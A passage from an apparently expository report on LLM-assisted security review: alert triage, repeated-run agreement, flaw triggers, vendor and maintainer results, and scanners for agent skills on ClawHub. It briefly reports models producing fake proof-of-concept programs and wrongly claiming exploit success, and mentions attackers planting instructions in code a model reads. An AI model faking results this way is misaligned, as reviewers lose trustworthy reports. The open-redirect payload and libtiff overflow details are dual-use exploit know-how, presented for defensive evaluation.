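The range check examines each number separately, so a harness that returned early unless two inputs were equal could pass. Each input could still take every value, but the harness would exclude any attack that needs them to differ. The path check confirms that Eva can reach the reported locations, but not that one execution visits them in order or carries the suspicious value between them. A mistake in a hand-written stand-in for a kernel function could also hide a flaw.

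Li and colleagues assume that the LLM is trying to write a faithful harness, and they don't defend against deliberate evasion. This is a serious limitation if an attacker can place instructions in the code that the model reads. Li and colleagues also developed the checks on the same 200 warnings they used for the evaluation, though with harnesses from a different model. They finalized the checks before the evaluation, but these may still suit the mistakes that these drivers provoke better than mistakes on new code.

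Still, a harness is much easier to audit than an explanation. A sceptical engineer can read it, widen an input and run Eva again. If somebody finds a new kind of mistake, the team can add a check for it and run that check on every alert already closed.

*VulnSAGE* sets a lower standard, because program analysis checks only the premises of the model's argument. For example, the model may dismiss an alert about an uninitialised field because a helper function fills it in. The analysis confirms that the program passes that object to the helper, but the model still judges whether the helper does enough. On 187 alerts, the system dismissed 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 actual defects. Of the 90 defects, 50 were synthetic test cases, and the system kept them all. The other 40 came from real projects, and it dismissed four of them and left one undecided.

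On two of the sets, switching off the premise checks raised the number of real defects wrongly dismissed from 2 to 3 out of 28, and the number of false alarms upheld from 4 to 14 out of 47. In this small sample, the checks therefore did more to stop false alarms from being upheld than to stop real defects from being dismissed.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Teams that can't build a harness often run the model several times and trust the verdict if it stays the same. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) tested this consistency check at Carnegie Mellon University, along with a second technique in which the LLM reads the reasoning from each run and then chooses a verdict.

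The evaluation used three collections of C programs: Juliet, which contains synthetic test cases; SV-COMP, from a competition for verification tools; and FormAI, which contains programs written by an LLM. Three mid-tier reasoning models, o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, reached at least 98% recall and 94.8% specificity on every collection. Recall is the share of real bugs that the tool identifies, and specificity is the share of false alarms that it dismisses. The consistency check alone reached these levels on Juliet and SV-COMP, but FormAI needed both techniques.

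These are very good rates. If a reviewer dismisses 2% of real bugs and 94.8% of false alarms, a dismissal divides the odds that an alert is real by about 47. With Tencent's mix of alerts, the break-even loss would be about $2,200, compared with $900 for the earlier example reviewer.

The rates may not hold on ordinary code, however. o4-mini could often work out which Juliet case it was reading, even after the researchers removed identifying details. A test with flipped verdicts suggested that the model was reasoning about the code instead of recalling answers, but it didn't rule out overfitting. The researchers therefore rely mainly on FormAI, for which they wrote their own unpublished labels. In a few cases, the model's explanation convinced them that their label was wrong. Such corrections are reasonable, but they tend to raise the model's score, because nothing prompts the researchers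 to recheck a label when the model makes the same mistake they did.

Repeated runs reduce only the errors that vary between runs. Suppose a model always wrongly dismisses 2% of real flaws and wrongly dismisses another 10% half the time. A single run then misses 7% of them. If the team closes an alert only when three runs all dismiss it, the share missed falls to 3.25%. Ten runs reduce it to about 2%, and more runs cannot reduce it below 2%.

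Such consistent errors can be common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 sampled answers to each of a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. For a smaller model prompted to reason step by step, 28% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. The models were older and the questions weren't about code, so these percentages don't apply directly to alert triage.

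The kernel test is closer evidence because BugLens and Codex closed those 11 to 18 real bugs by majority verdict over three runs. Requiring all three runs to agree on a dismissal would probably have kept some of them open, but most must have been wrongly dismissed in at least two runs.

Checking the reasoning might catch errors that repetition doesn't. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes VERA, which compares a model's recorded reasoning with the code. Major errors include citing a use of a pointer that doesn't appear in the code and reversing the order in which the program allocates and frees memory. This comparison can expose an invented safeguard. It is less likely to help with the audio alert, where the safeguard exists but the explanation omits an input.

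### Programs that trigger the flaw

The opposite kind of evidence is a program or input that triggers the flaw. VulnSAGE passes the alerts it upholds to an agent that tries to write one. In the image library libtiff, the flaw again involved storing a 64-bit number in 32 bits. The agent created an image file that gave the length of a block of data as 4,294,967,301 bytes. In 32 bits, that number becomes 5, so libtiff set aside five bytes and then tried to copy more than four billion into them. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses while a program runs, reported the overflow, and libtiff's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

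A trigger still needs checking, because a model can produce one that only appears to work. *PoC-Gym* (2026) found generated programs that printed the expected result without attacking anything, and others that contained their own copy of the vulnerable logic and never called the real project. *Ulysses* (2026) warns that a model judging its own exploit can wrongly claim success. A pipeline should therefore run the trigger against the unmodified project and confirm that the failure happens at the flagged operation.

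Klieber and colleagues also had an LLM write trigger programs, and their validity check rejected every one aimed at a false alarm. They conclude that a valid trigger is strong evidence of a real flaw. If a model has dismissed an alert, one valid trigger refutes the dismissal, no matter how many runs agreed on it.

A failed attempt to trigger a flaw is much weaker evidence than a successful one. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 100 Linux kernel flaws that security researchers had already exploited. They also gave it the patch for each flaw, which is far more help than an alert provides. With GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent triggered 56 flaws in one run and 64 after repeated attempts, so it still missed 36 real flaws. Many kernel flaws require several system calls to trigger, and some depend on the timing of parallel threads.

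At that success rate, one failed attempt divides the odds that an alert is real by only about 2.3. If the same rate applied to Tencent's alerts, about 12% of those without a trigger would be real, and closing them would save money only if a missed flaw cost less than about $120. After repeated attempts, the odds fall by a factor of 2.8, far less than the factor of 19 for the example reviewer.

Many attempts to reproduce a flaw also fail for unrelated reasons. *FORGE* (2026) cites results from CVE-GENIE, a system that tries to reproduce published vulnerabilities. Of 841 candidates, 110 failed during setup, 198 hit a time or cost limit, and 52 failed from other errors in the virtual machine or the LLM. A pipeline that closed these 360 cases as "not reproduced" would turn inconclusive results into findings of no flaw. VulnSAGE rightly leaves the earlier verdict unchanged when a run triggers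 nothing. Ten of the 35 real-project defects it correctly upheld had no working trigger.

### Where a team can get this evidence

The fees for running these systems are low. EVIDENT costs about $0.50 per attempt with GPT-5.5, less than half the price of Codex on the same warnings. Each attempt takes about 10 minutes, most of it spent on Eva. Three attempts on each of the 200 warnings would cost about $300, and closing 102 of those warnings, as EVIDENT did, saves about $1,530 in reviews. Pu and colleagues spent about $4 on average per attempt to trigger a kernel flaw, and about $6 when the attempt failed.

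Building the system takes far more work. EVIDENT's core has about 18,800 lines of code, including the connections to Frama-C and the stand-ins for kernel functions. It also needs a detector that reports the path a suspicious value takes through the code and an analyser that can rule out the error. This work may be worthwhile for a company that keeps scanning a large C codebase for memory errors, but a team with a few hundred alerts on a web application would do better to spend the time reading them.

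Triggers are possible for more types of flaw than proofs, but they need a running copy of the target. *Antiproof* (2026) notes that an accurate simulation can be hard to build if a program depends on special hardware or another company's login service. On 200 popular C and C++ projects, VulnSAGE reduced 45,440 alerts to 486 candidate defects, but 332 of them needed environments that its test container couldn't provide. It reproduced 104 of the remaining 154. Many upheld alerts are therefore likely to have no trigger, even with a good agent.

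Authorisation flaws are hard to confirm with a trigger because the program can run without errors and still do something wrong. AddressSanitizer detects a write outside an array, but no general tool has a built-in rule that only managers should see a salary page. If the team writes that rule down, an ordinary user's successful request for the page becomes a valid trigger. Closing the alert would still require evidence that ordinary users can't reach the page by any other route.

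Some alerts, such as those about weak hashing, depend entirely on written policy. Running the program only confirms that it uses the flagged function, which nobody disputes. Even a reproduced crash can leave a policy question open. Maintainers have responded to 26 of the defects VulnSAGE reproduced, and they declined two of them because the behaviour was intended.

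## When the language model reports a flaw that no rule found

An LLM reviewer that searches code by itself can report a flaw where the detector raised no alert. The missing alert is only weak evidence against the report, because the detector's rules may not be able to describe that kind of flaw.

### A check in the wrong order

OpenAI gives the example of a web application that takes a redirect address from a request, checks it against a pattern, decodes it and sends the user's browser there. Suppose the team wants to keep users on its own site, so the pattern accepts only a slash followed by something other than a slash or backslash:

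```
url = address from the request            (source)
if url does not match ^/[^/\\], reject it
url = percent-decode(url)
redirect the browser to url               (sink)
```

An attacker sends `/%2Fevil.example/login`. The second character is a percent sign, so the address passes the check. Decoding turns `%2F` into a slash, which gives `//evil.example/login`. Browsers read what follows two opening slashes as a site name, so the user lands on evil.example, perhaps on a copy of the real login page. If the program decoded the address first, the same check would reject it.

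A data-flow trace of this program correctly shows untrusted input, a pattern check, a decoding step and a redirect, but it doesn't show whether the check still limits the value after decoding. An analyser that treats the check as a sanitizer raises no alert, whether the check comes before or after decoding. An analyser that ignores the check raises an alert in both cases, even though the check works when it comes after decoding. Somebody could write a rule to flag checks that come before decoding, but they would have to think of that mistake first.

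Express, a web framework for Node.js, had a related flaw, catalogued as CVE-2024-29041. Express encoded a redirect address after the application had checked it, so a malformed address could lead to a site that wasn't on the application's list of permitted sites, even if the application's own code looked correct.

### Wrong permissions and wrong states

Authorisation flaws often involve no dangerous call. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Graylog, a log management application. A user with the "Reader" role may create access tokens for their own account. The request names the account that will own the token, but the vulnerable version checked the caller's permission without checking that the named account was the caller's own. A Reader who knew an administrator's public identifier could therefore get a token with the administrator's powers. The server's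 response looked the same as for a legitimate request.

Other flaws come from wrong assumptions about a program's state. For example, OpenAI's Codex Security found that a program called Thorium left old sessions valid after a password change, so a stolen session would keep working. Because the flaw is a missing step, a rule has no suspicious line to match.

Even so, language models may not be good at finding such flaws. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 132 real flaws in application logic and gave six agents 20 minutes and $5 for each attempt. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 23% of its attempts. Together, the six agents found 63 of the flaws. Access to the source code raised the average success rate only from 11% to 18%. With a larger budget on difficult cases, eight systems succeeded in 8 of 160 attempts. All 20 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts ended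 as "blocked", which doesn't show whether the model could find the flaws.

### Counting what the model adds

The added detection value of an LLM reviewer is the number of confirmed flaws that only the LLM found, per unit of review time and money, compared with scanning the same code with the detectors alone. It is easier to use upside down, as a price:

```
cost per added flaw = (M + N × c) / K

M = model fees for the search
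N = reports that match no detector alert
c = cost of reviewing one report
K = how many of those reports are real
```

Suppose a search costs $50 in fees and produces 30 new reports, three of which describe real flaws. If each report costs $15 to review, the total is $500, or about $167 per real flaw. The search is worth running if missing a flaw would cost more than that. Most of the money is spent reviewing false reports, so a more expensive model that produces fewer of them can lower the total cost. The count of added flaws is reliable only if the model searches without seeing the scanner's findings.

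Published evidence rarely includes all four numbers for the same code. Vendors tend to report findings without saying how many were real, and maintainers tend to report confirmed flaws without saying how much the model cost to use.

### Vendor figures

When OpenAI launched Codex Security as a research preview, it reported that the agent had scanned more than 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to a codebase) in 30 days and produced 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones. It also reported that during the test period, false-positive rates had fallen by more than 50%, and findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90%.

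The drops in false reports are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A drop from 80% to 40% would fit its description, as would a drop from 10% to 5%. OpenAI also says that critical findings appeared in fewer than 0.1% of commits, which it takes as a sign that reviewers see little noise. But an agent that missed most critical flaws would also produce a low figure. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many flaws the agent missed or say what a conventional scanner would have found in the same commits.

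The outside confirmations are better evidence. OpenAI reported flaws to several open-source projects, which led to 14 entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. But its published examples don't quite match its argument that the hardest flaws lie outside data flow. Of the 15 items listed, seven are memory errors such as buffer overflows, and others include a path traversal and an injection flaw. Only about four concern authentication, sessions or abuse of a workflow. Much of what the model adds seems to be familiar kinds of flaw that existing tools missed.

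### Detectors and agents on the same code

One early way to find more flaws with an LLM was to improve the detector's rules. In IRIS (2024), the model labels the methods in a project that could act as sources or sinks. The system inserts these labels into CodeQL query templates, CodeQL searches for paths from sources to sinks, and the model examines those paths to remove false alarms. In its original test, IRIS found roughly twice as many flaws as CodeQL alone.

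Later systems had the model do more of the searching, and general coding agents now do all of it. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of system with conventional analysers. Its test set included 105 known Java vulnerabilities of four types that all the tools below support.

| Tool | Flaws found, of 105 | Warnings counted |
|---|---|---|
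| CodeQL | 17 | 211 |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 801 |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60 | 117 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 275 |

With the newer GPT-5.4, IRIS still beats plain CodeQL, but it finds fewer flaws than it did with the older model and gives almost half as many warnings. The same GPT-5.4 found nearly twice as many flaws when it ran in Codex and chose which files to read. The researchers attribute the difference to rigid workflows that leave a stronger model little room to do better.

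IRIS's basic idea is sounder than these totals suggest. In a further test on 50 memory leaks in C and C++ code, the researchers told each tool which functions a project uses to allocate and release memory. With that information, CodeQL found 28 leaks instead of 3, Codex found 45 instead of 34, and Claude Code found 48 instead of 40. CodeQL had therefore missed many of the leaks because it lacked facts about the project, which a model or a person can supply.

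The agents also missed flaws. Of the 265 known flaws in the study, Codex missed 100 and Claude Code missed 73, and they tended to miss those in longer files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents searched for memory-allocation functions by name and overlooked the project's own allocation function. In ImageMagick, an image-processing program, Claude Code dismissed a memory leak because the code released the memory further down, but the function returned before reaching that point.

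Tests on known vulnerabilities also overstate the ability of a model that remembers them. Yang and colleagues removed names, version numbers and other identifying details from the software in their benchmark. When they restored these details for 20 of the flaws, the agents' success rate rose from 21% to 41%. In early trials for *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, some agents went online and found the published reports. Li, Jiang and colleagues blocked internet searches but left the projects' names in place, so their results probably overstate the agents' lead over CodeQL on old flaws.

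Their second test avoids most of this problem. They scanned current versions of 24 active projects or parts of projects, 21 of which postdated the models' training data. The last column below applies the $15 review price and adds the model fees.

| Tool | Reports | Real, of those examined | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 44 | 35 of 44 | $23 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 131 | 28 of 131 | $78 |
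| CodeQL | 6,874 | 125 of 829 | $99 |

Codex made few reports, and most were real. CodeQL's sample contained 125 real flaws, more than both agents' reports combined, but 72 of them came from a single multimedia project, GPAC, which also produced over 90% of CodeQL's warnings. The study doesn't report how many of the flaws found by the agents CodeQL also found, so each flaw that only an agent found cost at least as much as the table shows.

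Codex also decided which reports were real, including its own, so the labels may favour it. The researchers checked 621 of the labels by hand and agreed with 94%, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) found an even wider gap on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 50% of the flaws, and 78% of its reports were right. Semgrep found 17.5% of the flaws, and 20.5% of its reports were right. The difference was among the largest for SQL injection, where general-purpose models found 95% of cases and the rule-based tools found 32%, even though data-flow rules exist for this flaw.

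This comparison favours the models in several ways. The applications are public teaching material, so they were probably in the models' training data, and they contain about 26 flaws each. The detectors ran with default settings. Pellew and Raza also work for a company whose own scanner came first on their preferred score, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision, but sixth when the two were weighted equally. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 7 of the 26 applications, and a pipeline that stored those runs as "no findings" would have recorded seven deliberately vulnerable applications as clean.

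### What maintainers accepted

Maintainers decide what to fix, so their counts are a good check on vendors' claims. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the most favourable account. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations, found 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

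Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025. About 345 came from its AI pipeline, 41 from outside reports, and about 37 from other internal methods such as fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. One occurred when a table had more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit field, and years of fuzzing had missed it.

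Firefox already had extensive fuzzing and manual inspection, so most of these bugs are ones the older methods had missed. Earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had produced too many false reports to be practical. Mozilla says the main change was that the agent could now write and run a test case for each suspected bug. The company doesn't report its model fees or how many suspected bugs failed this test. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort. The severity ratings are based on predictable symptoms such as memory errors, and no one built a working attack.

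The results for curl, a very widely used tool for transferring data, were much worse. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that after the project enrolled in an Anthropic service that scans open-source code, it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email in November 2026. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

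Whether this is a good result depends on what counts as a confirmed flaw. At $15 a review, the 45 reports cost $135 per vulnerability or about $16 per genuine defect. The real cost was surely higher, since the team spent days on them. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they classify defects as vulnerabilities far too readily. The project had also recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, which accounts for part of the low confirmation rate for vulnerabilities.

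Invented flaws used to be the main complaint. In late 2025, curl closed its paid bounty programme under a flood of worthless AI-written reports, although AISLE, a company that sells an AI analyser, had already reported five confirmed vulnerabilities to the project and supplied 24 other fixes. Stenberg says that worthless reports have practically stopped since spring 2026 and that volume is now the problem. In one week that April, the project got seven reports, and Stenberg expected to publish one as a vulnerability. By late May, reports were arriving at more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 (Willison, 2026, *The pressure*).

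### Better at finding, or better at proving?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was a leap. The answer differs for finding flaws and writing exploits (inputs or programs that take advantage of flaws), two skills that are easy to confuse.

The gain on exploits is clear. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that could still distinguish the best models, so it looked at serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations. The number disclosed was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

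That rise could be due to a better model or to more spending on searches. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to search their code, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. On curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and made four false reports. Epoch AI suggests that earlier models had already found whatever it could have found there.

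But AISLE reports that the news prompted much more searching, and that a single release of curl then fixed 18 catalogued vulnerabilities, six of them found by AISLE. Neither the earlier tools nor Mythos Preview had reported these flaws, so a nearly empty report from one strong model is poor evidence that the code is clean.

A model that is better at exploiting flaws helps defenders even if it finds no more of them than its predecessors. If it can trigger a suspected flaw, it can discard its own wrong guesses, so people have fewer reports to read and can judge each one faster. Epoch AI expects most of the practical benefit to come from fewer false positives and better ranking by severity. The November curl reports give some reason to doubt that the ranking will be better, though Stenberg doesn't know which model produced them.

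### From a report to a confirmed flaw

A team should first try to reproduce the flaw in a sandbox, an environment with made-up accounts and no access to real systems. AddressSanitizer can confirm a memory error, but a logic flaw needs a test written for that flaw. Yang and colleagues used three kinds of evidence: a change in stored data, protected content in a response, and an outside event such as a message arriving at a listener they controlled.

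For the Graylog flaw, the test logs in as a Reader and requests a token for an administrator's account. The attack succeeds only if the server returns a working token. The Reader then requests a token for their own account, which the test must not count as a violation. Without this second request, a test that flags every successful response would seem to confirm the flaw. If a patch exists, the attack should also fail on the patched version.

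Next, the team or the agent reduces the problem to a small test. Codex Security extracts the code around a single input and writes a fuzzer for it. It can also use Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. In the redirect example, the test would contain only the pattern and the decoder, and would look for any address that the pattern accepts but that leads to another site. The test runs in seconds, gives the same result each time, and stays useful after the fix.

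Cutting code out of its surroundings can also remove whatever made it safe, so the team then has to check whether an attacker can reach the flaw in the real program. Many of the curl reports failed this check, even though they came with programs that reproduced the problem and nearly all described a genuine defect. Stenberg complains more generally that models combine options in ways no real application would, then report any odd result as a security flaw.

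The check should state what the attacker must already control. When Mozilla's agent looks for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, it may alter the browser's source code, but only code that runs inside the sandboxed process. This is fair because a sandbox escape begins after an attacker has taken over that process. Altering code outside the sandbox would invalidate the test.

The report should go to the code's maintainers only after that. Stenberg asks for a short opening paragraph written by a person, since AI-written reports are hundreds of lines long and repetitive. The reporter should check for duplicates and treat any suggested patch as another unverified claim. Projects differ on where to send the report. Since October 2026, curl has wanted flaws of low or medium severity reported in its public issue tracker and only more serious ones reported privately.

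### When reproduction fails

If the test never ran properly, the result is inconclusive, and the team should fix the setup and try again. If the program ran and nothing happened, the reported flaw is less likely to be real, but how much less depends on how good the agent is at triggering flaws.

In the kernel experiment by Pu and colleagues, one failed attempt divided the odds of a real flaw by about 2.3. Of Claude Code's reports on the 24 projects, 21% were real. At the same rate, about 11% of the reports that failed an attempt would still be real, and spending $15 to read one would be worthwhile if a missed flaw cost more than about $140. For Codex, about 63% of the reports that failed would still be real, so a team that discarded them would lose mostly good findings. These figures are rough because the success rate comes from kernel flaws.

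Mozilla's pipeline drops findings it can't reproduce, which makes sense when confirmed bugs alone keep more than 100 people busy. A team with fewer reports should mark these findings "not reproduced" and have someone read any that could cause serious damage. It can try the rest again when the code changes or a better model arrives. It shouldn't send unreproduced findings to outside maintainers, who would have to do the checking that the team couldn't.

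### Why keep the detector

OpenAI designed Codex Security to work without a scanner's report, but the company calls SAST tools "still very important" for enforcing coding standards and catching straightforward flaws at scale. The comparisons above might suggest that these tools matter less. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that the agents caught most of the known flaws that the conventional tools did, and CodeQL found at most three path traversals that nothing else did. That test may understate the value of conventional tools, because projects that already scan their code fix many simple flaws before anyone catalogues them.

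Tal and colleagues got a different result when they used their own scanner's findings as the reference. The models caught command injection and hard-coded passwords every time, but they reported only about half of the path traversals and between 8% and 48% of the places where a program set no limit on resource use. They often reported one example of a repeated flaw and left out the others. A rule checks every call that fits its description, so a team at least knows which patterns its rules cover.

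Repeatability matters most after a fix. If a detector's alert disappears and nothing else has changed, the fix removed it. But a model's report may disappear by chance. In Tal and colleagues' test, only 22 of the 161 extra findings appeared in all five runs.

Detectors are also cheap enough to run on every change. On the active projects, Semgrep took an average of 38 seconds and had no model fees, while Codex took 15 minutes and cost $5.38. CodeQL took 21 minutes, longer than either agent. At 50 commits a day, running a full Codex scan on every commit would cost about $270 a day per project, though an agent that reads only the changed code should cost much less. Running a model locally avoids the fees but can be slow. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), three local models needed 10 to 12 hours in total to read 224 files each.

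A confirmed flaw that only the model found can also help improve the rules. In the memory-leak test, CodeQL found nine times as many leaks when given the names of the project's own functions. If an agent discovers such a function, adding its name to the rules lets every later scan check all the code that calls it, without further model fees.

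## Disagreement over configuration files and agent skills

Disagreements about configuration files and agent skills are harder to settle than disagreements about program code, which a team can often resolve by tracing the data or triggering the flaw. Agent skills are bundles of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tell an AI agent how to do a task. Whether a configuration file or skill is dangerous depends on its purpose and how much authority it gets, and much of that information is outside the file. Scanners disagree widely about these files, and in many cases both verdicts are right because the scanners checked for different things.

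### Risky, vulnerable or malicious

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill named granola that copies a user's meeting notes into local files using the login token of the user's desktop app, as the skill's description discloses. The skill is risky because anyone who installs it gives an agent access to private meetings. It would be vulnerable only if it contained a mistake that an outsider could exploit, and malicious only if its author meant harm. One scanner, which looks for skills that could do a lot of damage, gave it a score of 100, compared with an average of 59 for skills the registry labels suspicious. The registry's final verdict was "clean", and both results are reasonable.

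How dangerous a skill is also depends on the user's set-up. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skill that deletes project files may be harmless if the agent can only read them, while a skill that sends data elsewhere becomes a working attack once the agent has network access and credentials. A scanner that reads only the skill has none of this information.

Estimates of how many skills are bad therefore vary widely. Zhuang and colleagues cite an audit called Semia, in which experts found at least one risk, such as a missing human approval step, in 301 of 541 skills. On the registry that Koc and colleagues studied, only 0.3% of skills got the verdict "malicious". The two figures don't conflict, because a missing approval step seldom means the author is an attacker.

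Rules and LLM reviewers can also disagree about configuration files without either being wrong. Suppose a file opens a storage folder to the public internet. A rule that looks for public storage raises an alert, and an LLM reviewer dismisses it after reading that the folder holds images for the company's website. The folder is public on purpose, so the team still has to decide whether it wants alerts about such folders.

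### Three scanners on one registry

ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Koc and colleagues collected the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May 2026. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, and Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw.

| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
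| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text, such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords | 6.6% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Instructions and declared capabilities, using rules and an LLM | 48.7% |

Any two scanners shared at most 10.4% of their combined flags. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner.

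These figures make the scanners look more contradictory than they are, because SkillSpector flags nearly half of all skills. Even if it had flagged all 4,434 skills that the static analyser flagged, the two would have shared only 13.5% of their combined flags. It actually flagged 79% of them, compared with 49% of all skills. SkillSpector also accounts for most of the 81.9%, since it flagged 26,527 of the 29,153 skills with a single flag.

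The disagreement between VirusTotal and the static analyser is harder to dismiss. They flagged similar numbers of skills, so both could have flagged up to 85% of the skills that either one flagged, but they overlapped on only 6.5%.

The registry combines the scanners' results into a final verdict. The next table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills in each verdict group.

| Final verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
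|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners specialise. Antivirus engines find known malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector finds skills that request too much authority or have undisclosed behaviour. They therefore argue that a registry needs several kinds of scanner and shouldn't base its decisions on any one of them alone.

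The specialisation is plausible, but the percentages are easy to misread. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills, including 150 of the 206 malicious ones, so fewer than 3% of the skills it flagged received a malicious verdict. A team that blocked every skill VirusTotal flagged would mostly block skills that the registry considers clean or only suspicious.

SkillSpector's 6.8% is also odd because the scanner flagged a third of clean skills and should have flagged at least as large a share of malicious ones, even by accident. Koc and colleagues suggest that the evidence against the malicious skills was mostly in bundled code and other material outside SkillSpector's scope, but this doesn't explain why its rate was lower than for clean skills. Missing results might explain it, because the study counts a failed or missing scan as "not flagged", and 1,247 skills had no usable SkillSpector result. The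 study doesn't report how many of these were among the 192 malicious skills that SkillSpector didn't flag, so it's unclear how many of the 192 it scanned and found nothing in, and how many had no result.

### An LLM as the final judge

ClawScan, the registry's review system, issues the final verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 99.6% of the decisions. The model receives the three scanners' results, along with the skill's origin and moderation history, and sometimes overrules the scanners. It cleared 41% of the skills that SkillSpector flagged, 35% of those that VirusTotal flagged and 31% of those that the static analyser flagged. It also labelled as suspicious or malicious 5,383 skills that no scanner had flagged.

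Some of these decisions are about policy. One skill judged malicious was a browser automation skill that openly promotes bypassing CAPTCHAs and bot detection. Installing it doesn't necessarily harm the user, and an antivirus engine may find nothing wrong with its files. But a registry can reasonably refuse to distribute it, much as antivirus vendors have a separate category for unwanted programs that aren't malware.

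Comparing SkillSpector's results with GPT-5.5's final verdicts is circular because GPT-5.5 received those results as input. It classified as suspicious 58% of the skills that SkillSpector had flagged and 18% of the others. SkillSpector may have been right about those skills, or GPT-5.5 may have followed its result, as several models followed a bare "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE" label in the tests by Shahriar and colleagues. SkillSpector also relies partly on an LLM, so both may misinterpret the same wording in the same way.

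The 75.3% in the table therefore measures how often SkillSpector agreed with a judge that had already read its report, and is not a detection rate. The same applies to VirusTotal's 72.8%. Koc and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask others not to treat the verdicts as ground truth. The circularity doesn't affect their figures for overlap between scanners, which don't use the judge's verdicts.

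A registry could measure how much the judge defers to the scanners by hiding their results from it on a random sample of skills and comparing its verdicts with and without them. To find out whether the judge or the scanners are right, the registry needs people to assess the skills without seeing any automated results.

### What two people decided

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared VirusTotal, a static analyser and an LLM scanner on the 61,990 skills in ClawHub's June 2026 listings for which all three gave a usable result. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of these skills (38%). All three flagged 446, so nearly all of their agreement was on skills that none of them flagged.

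The researchers needed the exact files in each skill to check the scanners against human judgement. The registry's public archive had gone offline, and their copy dated from March, so they kept only skills whose latest version matched that copy file by file. This left 276 cases, including 122 flagged by at least one scanner. They sampled 180 cases, and two annotators with five and seven years of experience judged each one without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements by discussion.

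They flagged a case if it raised a definite concern that warranted human review, such as one about privacy or money, even if the skill was not malicious. They did not flag a skill just for having a powerful capability if it disclosed the capability and had adequate safeguards. In the end they flagged 69 cases and passed 111. The rates below weight each sampled case by the number of cases it represents in the pool.

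| Scanner | Sensitivity: flagged, of the cases people flagged | Specificity: passed, of the cases people passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |

The estimates apply to the 276 cases, not the whole registry. Skills that nobody updated between March and June may well differ from the rest.

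Xiong and Zhang conclude that a majority vote cannot stand in for ground truth, though they do not report a score for one. Their published rates imply that people would have flagged about 107 of the 276 cases, and that at least two scanners flagged between 23 and 46 of those 107. A majority vote would therefore have caught 21% to 43% of the cases that warranted review, well below the 61% that the LLM scanner caught alone. The vote would have raised fewer false alarms, flagging about 4% to 8% of the other cases.

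Flagging every skill that any scanner flagged would have raised the share caught to only about 65%. Compared with the LLM scanner alone, this would have added about five correct flags and 20 wrong ones. People flagged 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed, so this approach would still have missed about 37 cases.

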